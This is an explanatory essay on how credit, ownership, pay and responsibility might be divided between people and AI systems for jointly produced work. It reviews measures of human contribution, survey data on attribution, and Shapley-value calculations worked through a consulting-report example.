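# Dividing credit and pay between people and AI systems for work they produce together

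## What is being divided, and among whom?

Generative AI systems are computer models that learn from large collections of human text, images and code and produce new material of the same kinds on request. When somebody uses one to write a report or a program, the result has at least two makers, and often many more, since the model would not exist without the company that built it and the people whose work it learned from. Dividing credit and pay for such work means settling whose name goes on it, who owns it, who gets the money and who answers for the mistakes. Courts, patent offices, journals and employers have rules for joint work, but they wrote nearly all of them for groups of people.

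This hardly mattered while the machine's part was small, but that part is no longer small at the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, researchers hand tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August those agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

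Most work in the US is still done without generative AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national survey which found that 45.2% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but for only 6.3% of total work hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that within most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. So two people with the same job title may be handing in work that involved very different amounts of AI, and their employer may not know.

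### Credit, ownership, pay and responsibility

"Who made this?" is usually four questions at once, about credit, ownership, pay and responsibility. Credit is public recognition as author, inventor or discoverer. Ownership is the legal right to control the work, for instance to license it or stop others from copying it. Pay is the money received for the work. Responsibility is the duty to explain the work, correct it and take the consequences if it is wrong. A novelist who writes alone and sells the book gets all four, which is probably why people treat them as one, but they can easily go to different parties.

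Long before AI, people could receive credit and pay for work without owning it. A staff programmer in the United States who writes a program as part of the job gets a salary and may earn colleagues' admiration, but the employer ordinarily owns the copyright from the start.

The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A customer who used as much would pay OpenAI about $150,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's name need not appear anywhere on the finished work.

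People who use AI can lose credit for their work while remaining responsible for it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, draws on an interview study of Chinese newsrooms by Qing Xiao and colleagues. Journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation, but many kept quiet about it because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigour. A journalist who checks every fact and takes responsibility for every line can still lose standing when colleagues learn about the AI use. Hiding it is a sensible response, but it prevents the newsroom from working out which uses are acceptable.

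Ye's other case runs the opposite way. The International Conference on Machine Learning had two policies for the people reviewing its 2026 submissions. One banned language models from reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them for understanding a paper and polishing prose, but limited how much of the critical assessment they could hand over. The organisers used hidden prompts to find likely breaches of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over them. Reviewers who paste in a model's objections are still formally responsible for them, even if they can't defend any of them. Detecting model use wouldn't identify this problem, because a reviewer might instead have tested the model's criticism, agreed with it and been ready to argue for it. Ye offers both cases as illustrations, and neither shows how common the pattern is.

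Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, call the reviewer's position "procedural ownership", which isn't ownership in the legal sense. The person prompted, reviewed and accepted the work, but may not have a claim to authorship that would survive questioning. They designed a workshop exercise around this gap. Groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with the AI agents, and have to work out whose idea the central framing was and who should answer for the main claim if it turns out to be false. The organisers predict that the log will settle neither question. They also build the materials themselves, so the exercise demonstrates the problem but doesn't test how often real logs fail. Still, it seems that no log could settle the question of blame, because a log can only show who typed what, and somebody has to decide who answers for it, preferably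 before anything goes wrong.

### The parties with a possible claim

Six parties could ask for a share of at least one of these things.

- The person who directs the AI decides what to make, sets the requirements and picks among the drafts. Effort is a poor guide to how strong this claim is. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, and not on how many steps the person performed. By that test, somebody who typed a hundred prompts and took whatever came back may have less of a claim than somebody who sent one draft back for a good reason.
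- The person who checks the work reads it, tests it, corrects it and approves it. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds the condition that matters here: the figure is subject to engineers' approval.
- The model's developer designed and trained the system and usually charges for its use.
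- The owner of the computers runs the chips that the model needs. This may be the developer, or a cloud company that rents machines to the developer.
- The people whose work trained the model include writers, artists and programmers, most of whom never dealt with the developer at all. Cao's argument for them is that a model's abilities rest on accumulated human production, so that how to share the resulting value among creators, platforms and technology firms is a question of justice.
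- The AI system itself did much of the drafting. Under present law it can't own property or sign a contract, so "the AI's share" of any payment ends up with a company or a person. Cao would deny it authorship as well, on the ground that its apparent purposes derive from its data, its design and human feedback.

One person or company often fills several of these roles. A freelancer typically both directs and checks the work. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer also owns the hardware and pays the developer nothing.

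### A report that sells for $1,000

Suppose a consultant and an AI system produce a report together. The consultant specifies what it should cover, the AI drafts it, and the consultant checks and corrects the draft. A client pays $1,000 for the report. The consultant working alone could have produced a report worth $200 in the same time. The AI could have produced one worth $700 without anyone specifying what to cover or checking the result.

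An obvious way to measure how much of the $1,000 the consultant made is to subtract the value of the report the AI would have produced alone. That report would be worth $700, so losing the consultant would reduce the value by $300. The consultant's report alone would be worth $200, so losing the AI would reduce it by $800. Economists call each of these losses a marginal contribution, meaning the value of the group's work with a party minus its value without that party. Both figures are correct, but they add up to $1,100, which is $100 more than the client paid.

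Separately, the two could make $200 and $700, or $900 in all. The extra $100 exists only because the consultant corrected a draft that the AI wrote. If either were removed, that $100 would disappear, so both marginal contributions include it.

| Way of counting | Consultant | AI | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What each could make alone | $200 | $700 | $900 |
| What the work loses without each | $300 | $800 | $1,100 |

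Paying each party what it could have made alone distributes only $900 of the $1,000, while paying each its marginal contribution would take $1,100. Dividing exactly $1,000 therefore requires a further rule for sharing the gain from cooperation. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which averages a party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined, but a contract or bargaining power alone could also settle the division.

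Marginal contributions can also add up to less than the price of the report. If the two overlapped so much that their joint report sold for only $850, their marginal contributions would be $150 and $650, a total of $800, leaving $50 unclaimed. In the extreme case, either of them alone could have produced the full $1,000 report. Both marginal contributions are then zero, because removing either one loses nothing, even though the client still pays $1,000 for work that at least one of them did.

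### What would have happened otherwise

All these figures assume that when a party leaves, nobody takes its place. An assumption about what happens without a given party is called a baseline, and changing it can greatly change the answer. Suppose the consultant could have used a rival company's model to produce a report worth $950. The original AI's contribution would then be $50 instead of $800. Likewise, if another consultant could have done the job equally well, the first consultant's contribution would fall from $300 to zero.

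The consultant's work would be worth $800 less with no AI at all and $50 less without this particular product. Neither figure is more correct. So "contribution", used carefully, means the difference a party made compared with a stated alternative in which that party was absent. A claim such as "the AI did 80% of it" has no definite meaning until someone states the alternative.

The same problem arises in real cases. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Because the 80% applies only to the extra speed, the simplest reading is that Anthropic without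 AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so removing the AI would reduce its present speed by about 40%.

Other figures about the same company are also in circulation. Claude writes over 90% of the code, and the daily volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times what it was in 2024. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published in September, reports the company's figure for the share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads". These figures could all be correct, and a person could still choose among them to make the AI's part look large or small. Lines of code measure output. Only METR's estimate tries to compare the work with what would have happened otherwise, which is what contribution means here.

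That estimate is also the least certain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If 11 weeks of inside access leave this much uncertainty, a consultant and a client are unlikely to determine the value of one person's part in one report. The 2026 disputes over credit for mathematical proofs found with AI involved the same difficulty, with far more at stake than $1,000.

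### Oversight work

The consultant's contribution to the $1,000 report includes oversight work, which is the human work of checking, rating, correcting and approving what AI systems do. The term also covers rating a model's answers so that developers can train it further. As AI does more of the drafting, more of the remaining human work is oversight. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

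Oversight work also matters for safety because alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend, is unfinished. Having a person read the output before anyone relies on it is one way to catch a system doing something else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly lists the oversight of AI agents as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with the share of research that AI performs and the use of computing power.

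The division of credit and pay could affect how well people do this checking. Suppose the consultant keeps only a small part of the $1,000, gets no credit, and still takes the blame for errors. The small payment is a reason to finish quickly, while the blame is a reason to check carefully only if errors come to light. The client may not be able to tell whether the consultant checked carefully, because checking a correct draft leaves it unchanged.

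## How much of a finished work can be shown to come from the person?

Even if careful checking leaves no mark on the $1,000 report, the client might learn something about the consultant's part from the text, the consultant's instructions to the AI, or a log of how the report was produced. Researchers have built measures on all three. Most produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the person's share of the work, but none measures how much less the work would have been worth without the person.

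### How much of the text the prompt explains

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that much of the information in a finished text came from the person if their instructions make the text easy to predict.

Language models make this measurable because they assign a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word), given what came before. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. A token the model was nearly sure of has a surprisal close to zero, and an unlikely one has a high surprisal. Adding up the tokens gives the surprisal of the whole text. The score then takes three steps:

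1. Compute the surprisal of the finished text without showing the model the person's input. Say it is 100 units.
2. Compute it again with the person's input placed before the text. Say it drops to 40.
3. Divide the drop by the original figure. The input explains 60 of the 100 units, so the score is 0.6.

The score is (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* given *x*)) / *I*(*y*), where *x* is the input, *y* is the text and *I* is surprisal.

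To test this, Xie and colleagues needed texts with a known amount of human input. They took 2,000 each of existing news articles, scientific paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then wrote new versions from less and less of each original: first the whole text, with a request to polish it, then only a summary, then only a title, and then only a subject of a few words. Poems had no subject level because their titles were already so short. For news, the inputs averaged 533, 78, 9 and 4 words. The scores generally followed the expected order for all four kinds of text, including when one model scored text that another had written. This is useful because services such as ChatGPT don't release the probabilities.

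Nobody in this dataset was working with an AI. The "human input" consisted of pieces of old texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The test shows only that the score rises as the prompt supplies more of the text.

The comparison with human judgment has a similar limitation. Three annotators judged 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs, deciding which of the two contained more human contribution. Their majority judgment matched the score in 95.93% of cases. But Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements were over pairs with a gap below 0.2. The figure therefore doesn't measure agreement on close cases, which are probably the ones people would argue about.

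They also built a version that needs no prompt. It assumes that a model with a good enough prompt would average no more than a fixed surprisal per token, and uses that limit to estimate the least human input that could plausibly have led to the text. For the Llama-3 model, the limit is about 0.55, so a text with an average surprisal of 1.1 per token would score 1 − 0.55/1.1 = 0.5. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

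Even if the score works as intended, it depends on things that have little to do with the person. With the same title as input, a longer article gets a lower score because the model has filled in more. A consultant who asks for 40 pages instead of 20 would get a smaller measured share despite doing no less work. Xie and colleagues also warn that informational contribution isn't the same as creativity, and that selecting, editing and arranging AI output, which is a good deal of what the consultant does, may be significant creative input.

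### Random codes that raise the score

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a very easy way to raise the score. They took a request that gave only a news article's title, added eight made-up codes and measurements such as "PX-7A9-A11", and told the model to work them into the article. These additions contribute nothing to the story, but the model would almost never produce them without the prompt and almost certainly will with it, so nearly all their surprisal counts as human contribution.

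These are the average scores for one model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the prompt supplied | Score |
|---|---:|
| The full article, for polishing | 0.85 |
| A title and eight random codes | 0.75 |
| A summary | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| A subject | 0.49 |
| A title and eight random codes, but with the codes missing from the prompt on record | 0.23 |

The two rows with codes cover the same 300 articles, and the other rows cover a subset of 30. Eight meaningless strings added more to the score than giving the model the article's key ideas did. For articles by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average was 0.85 with the full prompt on record and 0.15 with the codes left out of the record. A company that logs everything sent to the model and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

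To rule out the writing itself as the explanation, Amin and colleagues also added the codes to the end of finished articles and scored the identical text with and without the codes in the prompt. Across seven models and 300 news items per model, the score rose in all 2,100 cases, by an average of 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model. The version that needs no prompt also failed. It counts anything rare as human, so adding the codes raised its estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

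The score for a whole text is a weighted average of the scores for its parts, and each part's weight is its share of the total surprisal. Suppose the body of an article carries 400 units of surprisal and scores 0.40, while a line of codes carries 100 units and scores 0.95. The codes hold a fifth of the surprisal, so they raise the score for the whole article by 11 points, to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. Length and importance don't enter the formula, so an arbitrary code and a text's main finding count equally if they are equally hard to guess and the prompt makes them equally easy to copy.

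Cheating in exactly this way is unrealistic, since any reader would notice the codes. Subtler tricks had little effect. In a small trial, requiring two rare words added only about 3 points. But ordinary reports are full of names, figures and quotations that affect the score in much the same way as the codes. A consultant who pastes the client's own spreadsheet into the prompt would get a high score for the copied numbers. A high score for copied material would sometimes be right, since the exact identifier may be what matters in a laboratory protocol.

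The same arithmetic can lower the score of someone who corrects the text. In the earlier example, the report has 100 units of surprisal, of which 40 remain once the model has the consultant's brief. If the consultant then replaces a wrong figure by hand, and the right figure adds 5 units that the brief does not explain, the totals become 105 and 45, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Amin and colleagues saw scores fall after a different kind of edit. When they replaced up to two words near the end of finished articles with rarer synonyms, chosen at random or for their rarity, the average score fell by 5 to 6 points. This makes the score a bad basis for paying people to correct text.

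### Who wrote the prompt?

Amin and colleagues also raise a problem that a better formula wouldn't solve. Two consultants could have identical prompts and identical reports, even though one spent a week working out the brief and the other pasted in a brief written by a second AI. Because their transcripts are the same, any method that uses only the transcript must give both consultants the same number.

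Suppose the right answers are 0.8 for the consultant who did the thinking and 0 for the one who didn't. Giving both 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 each time, and giving both any other number is wrong by more for one of them. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the error is at least half the contribution in question. Using a more capable model can improve the estimate of which history is more common, but it can't show which one happened. Estimates could still be quite accurate on average if most people work in similar ways. That might be good enough for a survey, but a decision about one person's pay or grade depends on the estimate for a single document.

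This gap can arise even when the user is honest, because templates, search results and a company's standing instructions to the model all end up in the recorded prompt and are scored as the person's own. Proof that the person wrote every word of the prompt would still leave authorship of the output in question, since the US Copyright Office has concluded that merely providing prompts doesn't make someone the author.

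### What a model would have written anyway

The score described so far compares the prompt with no instructions at all. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) argue that this gives the user too much credit, because every user has to state the task. Their baseline is what a model writes when given only a task description, such as a headline. The paper takes its name from a baseball statistic that compares a player with a replacement any team could get cheaply.

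This method scores a document by its facts rather than its wording. A model lists the facts in a fixed format and writes new versions of the document from that list. The method then measures the surprisal of those versions, which is how improbable they are under a model given only the headline. It does the same with an article that a model wrote from the headline alone. If the versions built from the person's document have higher surprisal, the method deletes facts and repeats the comparison until a statistical test can no longer detect the extra surprisal. The score is the share of facts it had to delete.

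The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles written by people and 0.0 for articles that the model wrote from the same headlines. Having an AI translate the human articles into German or Korean and back, or rebuild them from bullet points, barely changed the results. This is an advantage over counting the words that came from a machine, because someone who works out an argument in Korean and has an AI put it into English keeps the credit for the argument.

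However, the measure isn't ready for judging individual documents. Articles by a different AI model also scored above zero, as did AI text reworded by a paraphrasing tool. Sharma and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing which fact to delete next, a slow one that tests every candidate and a quick one that works backwards from the end. The two methods' rankings of the same human articles had a correlation of only about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of an article's score therefore depends on a technical choice that no writer or client would know about.

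The baseline will also change as models improve. These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. A stronger model, or one that can search the web, would presumably produce more of the facts from the headline alone, so the journalist's score would fall even though the article hadn't changed. The lower score may be correct, because the journalist's contribution really would be easier to replace, but scores from different years wouldn't be comparable.

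The score also gives little credit for checking. Suppose the AI's draft of the report put the size of a market at $40 million and the consultant found that it was $4 million. The corrected figure is one fact among perhaps fifty, and the rest is what a model would have written anyway, so the score would probably be near zero. Yet that one figure might account for much of the $300 that the report would lose without the consultant. Somebody who had the AI write five drafts and picked the only sound one would also score low, since every fact in it came from the model. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that nobody should use a score as proof of authorship or as grounds for a penalty. People can come up with unoriginal ideas on their own, and writing on topics the model knows little about may get a different score for that reason alone.

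### Counting the edits

If the AI's draft was saved, a simpler approach is to compare it with the final version. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Machine translation researchers have long used such counts to estimate the effort people put into correcting a machine's output. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this research consistently found edit distance to be an imperfect guide to effort. A small change can take more judgment than a large but mechanical one.

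In their own experiment, the count depended strongly on the AI. Thirty beginners wrote audio descriptions, narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each wrote one from scratch, edited two poor AI drafts made with a minimal prompt, and edited two better drafts made with professional guidelines. Writing from scratch took about 38 minutes per video, editing the poor drafts about 31, and editing the better drafts about 14. People deleted an average of 11.3 passages per session from the poor drafts and 1.1 from the better ones.

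By that count, the editors contributed ten times as much when the AI did a bad job. A bad draft does leave more for a person to do, but 83% of the deletions from poor drafts just removed passages that repeated nearby ones, and a single video accounted for 64% of them.

Do and colleagues also propose an index that divides each finished description between the AI and its editors. It covers timing and voice as well as text, and it credits the AI with whatever survives from the draft. In the simplest case, an editor gets ten passages of equal length and can only keep or delete them. Deleting five gives the editor a 50% share, and deleting one gives 10%. An editor who watches the whole video and rightly changes nothing gets no share, the same as an editor who never watched it.

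The difference between those two editors matters because the beginners left in some subtle inaccuracies. The draft's existing wording could also influence how people revised it. If a passage is unchanged, someone may have approved it, or nobody may have looked at it properly.

Software can estimate human involvement from the final text alone, at least under controlled conditions. In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025) defined involvement using a standard measure of similarity between texts and trained a model to predict it. The typical error was about 0.06 on simulated academic writing. But similarity may not be the right measure, because a person who approved every sentence of an AI draft would still look uninvolved.

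### Records of the process

Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what need evidence of how the text was produced. A provenance record supplies this evidence by documenting how a work was made, by whom and with which tools. It might be an authenticated log of the conversation with the AI, a revision history, or credentials attached to the file. A good record could show whether the consultant built up the brief over three days or pasted it in at once, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't determine the brief's value.

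Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, break each conversation in such logs into goals, such as a day's itinerary for New York, and each goal into small, checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. Language models then trace who introduced or changed each requirement, and whose earlier message led to it. People who checked samples of this tracing found it over 90% accurate.

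Across 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals and 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. Its influence was greater on smaller decisions. In data analysis, it eventually introduced more of the requirements than the users did. So a person can largely set the overall direction while the AI decides many of the details.

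This approach captures some checking that the other measures miss. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the AI's influence, 60% came after the AI's output, such as a draft, made the user notice something that was missing or needed changing. The log records that reaction as the user's contribution, even if it is only one sentence.

But the number of requirements doesn't measure value either. In simulations where one model played the user and another the assistant, it had practically no correlation with the quality of the result. The assistant's share of the requirements also rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vaguer directions. The higher share may be fair when users are vague, but basing pay on these shares would give people a reason to dictate details they don't care about.

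A chat log omits any work the person does outside the chat. A consultant may phone an expert, redo a calculation on paper, or read the draft for four hours and find nothing wrong. The log will show only a message approving the draft, which a consultant who never opened the file could also have sent.

People learn something from these records. Kim and colleagues had ten participants plan trips with an AI and then look at an analysis of their own conversations. Afterward, participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One said they agreed with the final plans but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study was small, and participants may have lowered their ratings partly because they deferred to the numbers the tool had just shown them.

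In a smaller exercise in the same study, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed the same conversations between students and an AI about an assignment. They broadly agreed on how the students had used the AI, but one gave a student 0 for the work and the other left that student's mark at 100. They needed a rule about what kind of help was acceptable, which they could not have got from a more detailed log.

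Detailed records can also lead people to hide how they work. Ye points out that people will switch from logged tools to private ones if employers read a log as proof that someone did less "real" work. Ye proposes naming in advance the judgments that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct, instead of recording every prompt. For the $1,000 report, the consultant might have to state which sources support the main figures and why the conclusion follows. This would leave some evidence of checking even when the text doesn't change. The requirement could still become a formality, particularly if the client never asks a follow-up question.

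### How people assign credit

If measurement can't settle the matter, one could ask what people consider fair. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at one large technology company. Participants imagined writing something for work with a partner. At random, 78 were assigned a human colleague and 77 an AI system. No participant rated both, so none compared the two directly.

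For each kind of help, participants chose one of seven levels of credit, which the researchers scored from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship. The labels in the table show the credit the partner gets at each average score.

| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 (no credit) | −2.15 (acknowledgment) |
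| Checks facts | −1.95 (acknowledgment) | −1.72 (acknowledgment) |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 (secondary author) | −0.79 (secondary author) |
| Writes an equal part | −0.67 (secondary author) | −0.16 (equal author) |
| Writes most of the text | 0.59 (primary author) | 1.19 (primary author) |
| Writes all of the text | 2.05 (primary author) | 2.70 (sole author) |

The AI generally got less credit than a colleague for the same contribution, but the gap was not statistically clear for checking facts, adding ideas, making recommendations or turning notes into a coherent text. When the partner wrote a complete text without being asked, the AI's average credit was slightly higher than the colleague's, though that difference could be due to chance.

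He and colleagues found some of the reasons in the written comments, where participants mentioned the effort that writing takes a person, the human's responsibility for the result, and the view that an AI is a tool someone has to direct. These are reasons to give an AI less credit than a person for the same effect on the text. A measure based only on the text could therefore be perfectly accurate and still produce a division of credit that many people would reject.

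Participants seem to treat checking as a minor service when someone does it for them, but as a mark of authorship when they review an AI's draft. They would give a colleague who checks facts an acknowledgment but no authorship, and rank that colleague well below one who contributes ideas. Yet several treated human review as decisive when the AI had done the writing. One would make the AI the primary author if nobody reviewed its text, but would give it no more than half the credit if a person had directed and reviewed the work.

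The survey is limited because all the participants worked for one company, and almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs. The scenarios also began by telling participants that they were writing the text, which may have led them to give themselves more credit. The study predates the widespread use of AI agents, and one participant thought it impossible for an AI to contribute ideas or text before a human had.

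It also covered recognition, not money. One participant thought the two were inseparable, reasoning that attribution exists to determine who gets paid and that a machine needs no credit because nobody pays it. The company that runs the machine is usually paid, though.

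## What share does the Shapley value give the person and the AI?

The Shapley value provides a way to split the client's $1,000, which measures of text and surveys of opinion do not. It treats the parties as joining the work one at a time and gives each the average of what it adds across all possible orders. If the consultant joins first, the consultant adds $200, which is what a report made alone would be worth, and the AI then adds $800. If the AI joins first, it adds $700 and the consultant adds $300. Averaging the two orders gives the consultant $250 and the AI $750, which add up to what the client paid.

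With two parties, each gets what it could make alone plus half of the extra value, here $100, that only the two together can produce. The person's share is therefore half of (what the person could make alone + the total − what the AI could make alone).

### The formula and its four conditions

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced the method in *A value for n-person games* (1953). It needs one number for every possible group of parties, namely what that group could earn without the others. If *v*(*S*) is that number for a group *S*, and there are *n* parties in all, the share of party *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that leaves *i* out, of

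|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where |*S*| is the number of parties in the group. The square bracket holds what *i* adds to the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives four:

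- The shares add up to the value of everyone's work together.
- Two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- When the same parties earn money from two separate projects, each party's share of the total is the sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley listed only three conditions because his first combined two of those given here, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*.

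The $1,000 report shows why only one split meets the conditions. The report can be treated as three separate projects whose values add up to its own. The first earns $200 whenever the consultant takes part. The AI adds nothing to it, so the consultant gets the $200. The second earns $700 whenever the AI takes part, and the AI gets all of it for the same reason. The third earns $100 only if both take part. Both add the same amount to it, so they get $50 each. In total, the consultant gets $250 and the AI gets $750, as before. The same decomposition works for any number of parties.

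The condition about separate projects is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano says it has less normative content than the others and mainly keeps the calculation simple. But the economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without it. Young required instead that a party's pay depend only on its own marginal contributions. Only the Shapley value meets this requirement while also sharing out the whole and treating equals equally. Someone who dislikes the result therefore has to reject one of these three requirements, most likely the requirement that pay depend only on what a party adds.

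### What the AI could do alone

The consultant's share depends heavily on the value of the report the AI would have produced alone, which the client never bought. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Consultant | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI's report alone is worth $700 | $250 | $750 |
| The AI's report alone is worth $950 | $125 | $875 |
| Nobody may sell an AI report that a person hasn't approved | $600 | $400 |
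| Either party alone could make the full $1,000 report | $500 | $500 |
| The consultant adds nothing to the AI's $700 report, which sells for $700 | $100 | $600 |

When the value of what the AI could produce alone rises from $700 to $950, the consultant's share halves, even though the consultant does the same work and the client gets the same report.

A rule that requires human approval has the opposite effect. It reduces the value the AI can produce alone to zero, so the consultant's share rises from $250 to $600, though the report is again the same. Journals, courts and regulators that insist on a responsible human therefore change the division of value, intentionally or not, as well as the quality of the work.

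Much of that $600 is for the signature. If the consultant signed the AI's $700 draft without reading it, the consultant's share under the approval rule would still be $450, half the sum of $200 and $700. Without the rule, it would be $100. Careful work adds $150 to the share in both cases, so the approval rule raises the consultant's share by $350 without increasing the reward for checking the draft. The calculation assumes that the client can tell a $1,000 report from a $700 one.

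In the last row of the table, the consultant gets $100 despite changing nothing, because the consultant could have produced something without the AI, and in half of the orders the AI hasn't joined yet. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone, which isn't guaranteed. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a team that only picks one of its members' answers can't beat a perfect judge who always picks the better answer. A consultant who only accepts or rejects the AI's figures can still beat the AI on average, but to beat that judge, the consultant has to come up with answers that neither the consultant nor the AI had at the start.

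Shares can be negative. If the consultant introduced errors that cut the joint report's value to $400, the formula would give the AI $450 and the consultant −$50. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies Shapley values to teams of AI agents, treats a negative share as a sign that an agent made the result worse. This helps find a faulty component, but if the formula set pay, the consultant would owe the AI company $50.

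### Who counts as a party

If a second, equally able consultant is available, but the client still buys one report and two consultants together do no better than one, each consultant gets about $117 and the AI gets about $767. If a second identical AI is added instead, the consultant's share rises only from $250 to about $267, and the two AIs split the remaining $733.

Adding more copies of the AI would hardly change the consultant's share. With any number of identical AIs, the consultant adds $200 when joining first and $300 when joining later, so the share can't exceed $300. Such a small effect seems wrong for something a company can copy almost for free. In a competitive market, the price of an abundant good tends to fall towards the cost of supplying it, whoever invented it.

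Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, works through a market in gloves where a matched pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. When one person has a right glove and two people each have a left glove, the Shapley value gives the person with the right glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. Under competitive pricing, the two with left gloves would get nothing. Shapley attributes their share to bargaining power, since they could collude to raise the price. This reasoning is less convincing for copies of one AI model, because a single company owns them all and could be counted as one player.

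Under the Shapley value, redundant parties split the value that they duplicate, as *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) correctly says. The second consultant gets the same $117 as the first because the Shapley value averages over both orders of arrival. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* says that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing, which is true of whoever arrives second in a given order but not of the Shapley value.

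Splitting up the AI's side also changes the result. If "the AI" is three parties (the developer, the owner of the computers and the people whose work trained the model) and the model can't run unless all three take part, they share the $700 among themselves. But producing the extra $100 now requires four parties, so the consultant gets only $25 of it, and the consultant's total falls from $250 to $225. With the approval rule in force, it would fall from $600 to $400. The consultant's share falls even though the work is the same, so a company that helps decide who counts as a party has an interest in adding more.

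### What does "absent" mean?

Whether another copy of the AI counts as a party or as part of the background makes a far bigger difference. If the copy is a party, the consultant gets $267. If it is instead a free substitute that the consultant can use when this AI is absent, the consultant "alone" could make the full $1,000 report, and would get half the sum of $1,000 and $300, or $650. A second consultant who is available for free has the opposite effect. The AI "alone" is then worth $1,000, and the original consultant gets $100.

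What it means for the AI to be "absent" depends on the purpose of the comparison. A client deciding which AI service to renew should probably compare each service with the next best one. Someone asking how much society gains from AI in general would compare it with no AI. Neither comparison settles what a consultant and a developer owe each other. They would have to agree on a baseline before they start, because afterwards each would know which baseline favours them.

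Even with an agreed baseline, most of the numbers have to be invented. The Shapley value requires a value for every possible group of contributors, which means three values for two parties and 63 for six. Only the full group did the work, so the client's payment supplies just one of them. Contributions also affect one another. Without the consultant's brief, the AI would have written a different draft of the report, not just an uncorrected one. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which gives guidance on AI use in information theory, describes a case where a person's reduction of a problem makes an AI's lemma possible, and the lemma makes the rest of the person's proof possible. It advises authors to describe who did what instead of stating percentages.

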